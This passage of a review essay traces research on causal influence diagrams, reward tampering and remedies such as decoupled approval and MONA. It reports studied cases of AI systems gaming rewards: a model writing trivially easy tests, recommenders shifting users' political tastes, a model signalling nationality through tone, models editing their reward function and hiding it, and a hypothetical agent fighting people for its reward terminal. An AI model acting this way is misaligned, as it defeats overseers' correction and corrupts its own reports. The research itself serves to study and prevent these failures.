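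The method is therefore safe only if Z is stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. This seems optimistic for someone who gets most of their news from one recommendation system. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is hard to prove, and point out that the earlier designs also implicitly depend on it.

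Their own experiment used an unstable environment, a simulated recommendation system in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The more accurate a system was, the more often it showed users the same topics, and the faster their tastes changed.

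### Later theoretical work

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt connected path-specific objectives to Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for safe shutdown. In her proposal, the agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions can't change the probability of receiving one. This is a path-specific objective with the path from the action to the instruction blocked. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and others, used the diagrams to define intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond and colleagues, combined MAIDs with interventions and counterfactuals.

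The work on games continued into 2025. An ordinary MAID assumes that all the agents agree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) lets the agents disagree about the game and about one another's beliefs. Its example is an AI system undergoing evaluation. The paper found that the usual equilibrium concepts are often unrealistic in this setting and proposed one based on repeated best responses.

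Other papers applied the single-decision tools without extending them. *MONA* (2025) uses the test for instrumental control to prove that an agent trained with the paper's method has an incentive to control the state immediately after its action, but not later states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers includes no comparable follow-up to the multi-decision criteria or path-specific objectives, but the copy saved in April 2025 has no papers later than 2024.

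## Who used the tools and which were left unused

Citations are a poor measure of whether anyone used these tools. An undated entry in the Australian National University's research portal lists 50 citations for the tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues in Scopus, an index of academic literature, but a citation can be a passing mention. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) is about agents that reward one another directly, and it mentions the reward tampering literature as a possible connection for future research. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* explains influence diagrams using the example of a recommendation system, which spreads the idea but doesn't apply it in new work.

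A stricter test is whether another paper's argument relies partly on a theorem, algorithm or diagram. Causal influence diagrams pass it most often, although many of the people who used them had ties to the group.

### Diagrams in other papers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) is the fullest application by researchers outside the group. Kasirzadeh and Evans started from the standard diagram of an MDP, with a state that records a user's recent clicks, and found that it left out the user's reasons for clicking. In their example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's state is the same for both students, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

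Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore added a node for the user's hidden interests. Recommendations can change these interests, and the interests affect later clicks. The diagram now has a path from a recommendation through the user's interests to later rewards, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on those interests.

They also ran a simulation in which a Q-learning agent recommends a series of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the other side makes the simulated users more partisan. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning their tastes. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which made left-wing posts more rewarding to recommend later. It exploited this effect with all the users except the centrist.

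One simulated user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones. If eight right-wing posts raise the 40 percent to 75, the highest value the simulation allows, those eight posts get about 2.4 fewer clicks than left-wing posts would have, but the next 15 left-wing posts get about 5.3 more. As in DeepMind's gridworlds, the researchers built this opportunity into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how real users would respond.

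Kasirzadeh and Evans rely more on the diagrams in their argument about remedies. They point out that the user is part of the recommender's environment, not its reward function, which just counts clicks. They argue that three designs from the tampering paper (the TI-considering, direct learning and counterfactual agents) can't be transferred to recommenders, because these designs assume that the hidden parameters don't influence the next state. In a recommender, the user's interests have to influence the next state, or clicks would carry no information about them.

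They think the TI-ignoring agent is more promising, although the tampering paper makes the same assumption for that agent. They are really describing the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives*, which maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. They object that if users become interested in politics on their own, the system will keep relying on an outdated model. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate natural changes in taste from those the system caused, and nobody had worked out how to do that in general.

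In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman, who was also outside the group, used diagrams to specify agents rather than analyze them. Each agent has one diagram of the world it learns from and another of a deliberately altered world in which it plans. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and then carries it out in the real one.

Holtman's main example has an input terminal where people can correct the agent's reward function. The current function gives a reward of 10 for a batch of paperclips, but the agent could use the terminal to enter one that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever happens. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the world would enter the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 percent chance of winning. Holtman removes this incentive by redrawing the planning diagram so that all future rewards depend on the function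 in force at the start, and no arrows run from later terminal signals to later actions.

These are the same two changes that produce a TI-ignoring agent. Holtman came to them through earlier work on indifference, including his own, and says the diagrams show visually what previously took dense mathematical proofs. For the rule that an agent is indifferent to variables that are not on the path to its utility, he refers readers to the proofs in *Agent Incentives*. Those proofs cover agents that make one decision, and his agents make many, but this simple rule holds regardless of the number of decisions.

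He also acknowledges what the design leaves out. The agent doesn't care about the terminal's signal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap closer. A stranger problem is that the people in the agent's planning world have a terminal that doesn't work. If the agent models them accurately, it may expect them to attack it, which can affect what it does in the real world.

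Other papers took less from the diagrams. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent that runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only until the door opens. Hutter is the only one of the three from the group, though they thanked Everitt for feedback in an early version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The 2021 paper uses the diagrams' drawing conventions and one of the 2019 incentive concepts to state that the agent gains nothing by influencing the outside world, but its safety proof depends on a prior that favors models in which the outside world does not change during an episode.

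Cohen and colleagues need this prior because a diagram describes the world as it is, while the agent acts on what it has learned. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process that later changes this number. Both this belief and the correct one fit all the agent's experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behavior.

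Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) used both the theory and the software in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. Two of the four authors, Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa, had not worked on the group's earlier papers. The team studied when a predictor makes the disparity between two groups larger than it is in the training data. In one example, 80 percent of male job applicants studied mathematics and 20 percent studied statistics, and the proportions are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher than women's. But a predictor that must output "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest errors by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician, so it passes 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a gap of 60 points.

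If the system instead predicts a probability and training penalizes the squared error, the gap returns to 1.2 points. For loss functions of this kind, Ashurst and colleagues prove that a predictor can have an incentive to widen a disparity only if the diagram allows gender to have value of information. Giving the system each applicant's gender therefore removes the incentive, though many people would first try withholding it.

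They also used PyCID to generate 1,000 random six-variable models that met one of their two graphical criteria and 1,000 that met the other. The best predictor widened the disparity by more than 0.01 in only 20 percent of the first set and 16 percent of the second. The completeness theorems show that a permitted effect occurs in some model, and this experiment gives an idea of how often. It concerns fairness, so it doesn't directly test the group's expectation that permitted incentives are nearly always real, but it is a reason to be cautious about that expectation.

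*Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) combined control incentives with multi-agent diagrams to define a kind of manipulation. Suppose a shopping assistant learns a buyer's tastes from the buyer's choices, and a seller's agent can influence those choices. The seller's agent may have an incentive to manipulate the buyer if the diagram contains one path from its decision through the buyer's choice and the assistant's purchase to its own reward, and another from its decision to the assistant's reward. Ward presented this in a talk that aimed only to define the problem. He was the sole author and was outside the group at the time, but by 2023 he was publishing with Everitt, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group.

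The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues is a borderline case. It uses ordinary causal graphs, similar to Everitt and Hutter's, to show whether an agent's policy can affect the reward function it learns. These graphs have no special nodes for decisions and utilities, and the main proofs are algebraic. Of the four authors, Leike, Orseau and Legg had all written with Everitt, and only Armstrong came from outside that group.

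### The less popular tools

A few researchers built on the corrupt reward MDP. Kosoy's delegative learning and the 2019 paper on spiky corruption both addressed problems it had raised, and the DeepMind group extended it for REALab. Recent definitions of reward hacking keep its two reward functions but not its corruption function. Some later papers cite the 2017 work mainly for terminology. For example, *MONA* cites it for "reward tampering", although the 2017 model doesn't single out tampering.

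Quantilization was used less. Everitt and colleagues called their general version of it impractical. *MONA* mentions quantilization in one sentence, citing Taylor's original proposal rather than the 2017 adaptation.

Holtman's design closely resembles the TI-ignoring agent, and the group's path-specific objectives generalize the TI-ignoring agent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also recommends three methods from the tampering paper for language systems that might manipulate the people who rate them, but it does not demonstrate the methods. None of the outside papers above uses belief-based rewards, which are meant to prevent an agent from feeding its own reward function misleading inputs.

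REALab was an internal DeepMind platform, which probably limited its use by others. Its main result was the evidence for decoupled approval. PyCID is public, and Ashurst and colleagues show that it can support real research, but two of them belonged to the group that wrote PyCID. Its development had apparently stalled by 2025.

The tools were probably used more than this record shows. Companies don't publish everything they try, and a designer who sketches a diagram to check an idea has no reason to write a paper about it.

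### From decoupled approval to MONA

Decoupled approval had more influence on language model training, though in a changed form. Uesato and Kumar, who helped develop it in 2020, wrote *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) with seven others. Outcome-based feedback depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process-based feedback covers each step of the reasoning.

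The difference matters even in arithmetic. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and one trained on full worked solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning still contained a mistake 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for the second.

The 2022 paper describes the decoupling algorithms as a particularly pure version of process-based feedback, because they prevent the feedback from depending directly on outcomes. It also argues that process-based feedback removes the incentive to tamper, since a rating of one action doesn't go up if that action later changes the user's preferences. It presents this as a motivation that still needs testing. Its experiments didn't use decoupling, and a model solving word problems has little opportunity to tamper.

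Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has a more direct connection to tampering. It trains the agent to choose each action for the sum

r_MONA = r^I + r^A.

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent gets no credit for rewards it receives at later steps.

In one experiment in *MONA*, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it gained nothing from easy tests, because the test-writing step got no credit for the later success of the code. It earned less observed reward but wrote better programs,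 as measured by a separate set of tests. The setup is close to the one in the tampering paper, since the model writes part of its own reward function.

MONA seems to have come out of the group's work. Its lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, had written the paper on path-specific objectives with Carey and Everitt. *MONA* thanks Everitt for conversations about applying the diagrams and Uesato for conversations about process supervision. Besides its theorem on instrumental control, *MONA* describes the redesigned recommender from *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA with no environment reward. It says decoupled approval is similar but has stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations. But it also says an older proposal, Paul Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents, had a similar goal.

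MONA adopts approval and short-sighted optimization from the 2020 work but leaves out decoupling, since the overseer rates the action the agent actually takes. This is a reasonable choice because approval and short-sightedness accounted for most of the improvement in REALab. But *MONA* acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. Decoupling was meant to weaken this kind of incentive, although it works only if the manipulation raises all ratings equally.

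A variant that *MONA* describes as conceptually related to decoupled approval failed. In a loan task, the model first rewrites an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicts the right answer perfectly. They let a frozen model make the decision after each rewrite and used the result as the rating, instead of asking an overseer to rate the rewrite. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through a more positive or negative tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on the hint. This failure is weak evidence against decoupling itself, because the 2020 algorithms used a supervisor's ratings of separately drawn actions and didn't play out an episode to obtain them.

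The failure did show that approval becomes less safe when it depends on actual outcomes. At the extreme, an overseer who lets every plan run to the end and rewards the result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to explore the cases between that extreme and approval that ignores outcomes. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid environment from the original paper, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice.

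| Training method | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data released with the original paper, so they are not an independent replication. For the last row, he replaced the exact approval with the difference between two learned predictions, one of intended behavior and one of hacking. The agent rarely did anything useful. Heath concludes that it was undertrained, since it had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom finishes the task also has few chances to cheat at it, so the zero is only weak evidence that this setup prevents cheating.

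### Reward tampering in language models

Studies of language models have mostly adopted the term "reward tampering" without the mathematics. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) uses it to mean that a model with access to its own code alters the training process to increase its reward. This resembles reward function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't obviously include falsifying the reward function's input, which they call RF-input tampering. In an earlier stage of Anthropic's experiment, a model altered a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Everitt and colleagues would call this RF-input tampering if the reward depends on the checklist, but Anthropic treats it as a milder form of misbehavior that comes before tampering.

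Anthropic trained models in a series of situations that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery, and then gave them a chance to edit their reward function. The models edited it in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the edit in 7 of those. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. An influence diagram can't explain this difference, because a diagram of the test situation would be the same for both models: each would have received more reward by editing the function. The models differed in their training history, which the diagrams don't represent.

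The result also bears on Turner's argument that trained agents need not seek reward. The models that tampered had never been able to change their rewards during training, so the behavior had to come from something more general they had learned. Yet tampering was very rare, even after training that encouraged cheating and when the models were told they were in training. This looks more like cheating that sometimes generalizes than like consistent maximization of reward. The evidence is also old and comes from much weaker models, and Anthropic made no claims about what the leading models of the time would do in realistic conditions.

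Some of the more recent work draws on the earlier research without using its theory of incentives. The 2025 study of self-evaluation takes a distinction from it, Çağatan and Zhao take a set of test environments, and Heath cites the tampering paper only for its taxonomy of problems. *MONA* and the 2026 paper on eliciting latent knowledge make some use of the theory.

### Why so many tools went unused

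The best-documented explanation is that designers often don't know the causal structure. Kasirzadeh and Evans had to correct the obvious diagram of a recommender before it showed the problem they were looking for. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a deeper difficulty in the group's own leading example, the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks. They argue that whether it counts as safe depends on where the model of the user came from.

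Suppose designers train that model on people's behavior. If people's opinions responded differently to posts, the data would change, and so would the model. The original diagram doesn't show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if the rules that determine the variables other than the agent's decisions don't depend on one another in this way. Learned components, which make up most of a modern AI system, often violate this condition. *Discovering Agents* leaves open whether a more general analysis could allow for such dependence.

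The claim that some designs need objectives nobody can write down is also well documented. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt the predicted-clicks recommender for this reason, since it needs a model of how a person's tastes would develop without the system's influence. Direct learning and belief-based rewards have similar requirements. MONA avoids the problem by using an overseer's ratings, which may be one reason its approach was easier to apply to language models.

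The shift from purpose-built reinforcement learning agents to pretrained language models is a plausible explanation, but it is an inference that none of the papers above states. Current-RF optimization changes how an agent plans, and a language model trained in the usual way has no separate planning component for a designer to modify. Designers can still change the feedback during training, which is nearly all that approval-based methods require. But the shift can't be the whole explanation, because most of the remedies also failed to transfer to the reinforcement learning recommenders that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied, which are the kind of agent the theory was made for.

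Heavy computing requirements are a documented limitation of some designs, but only an inferred reason for their neglect. They probably explain why nobody would want to run the general quantilizer, and they count against the counterfactual agent. They don't explain the neglect of the TI-ignoring agent, whose planning problem is no harder than an ordinary one. Drawing a diagram requires almost no computation.

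Developers may also have seen no need for these methods. *MONA* says that its own method is probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025, and advises developers to improve their monitoring first. An agent trained with MONA learns only plans its overseer understands, so it will miss good plans the overseer doesn't understand. The paper makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. It warns that training against such a monitor leaves behind the failures the monitor can't detect.
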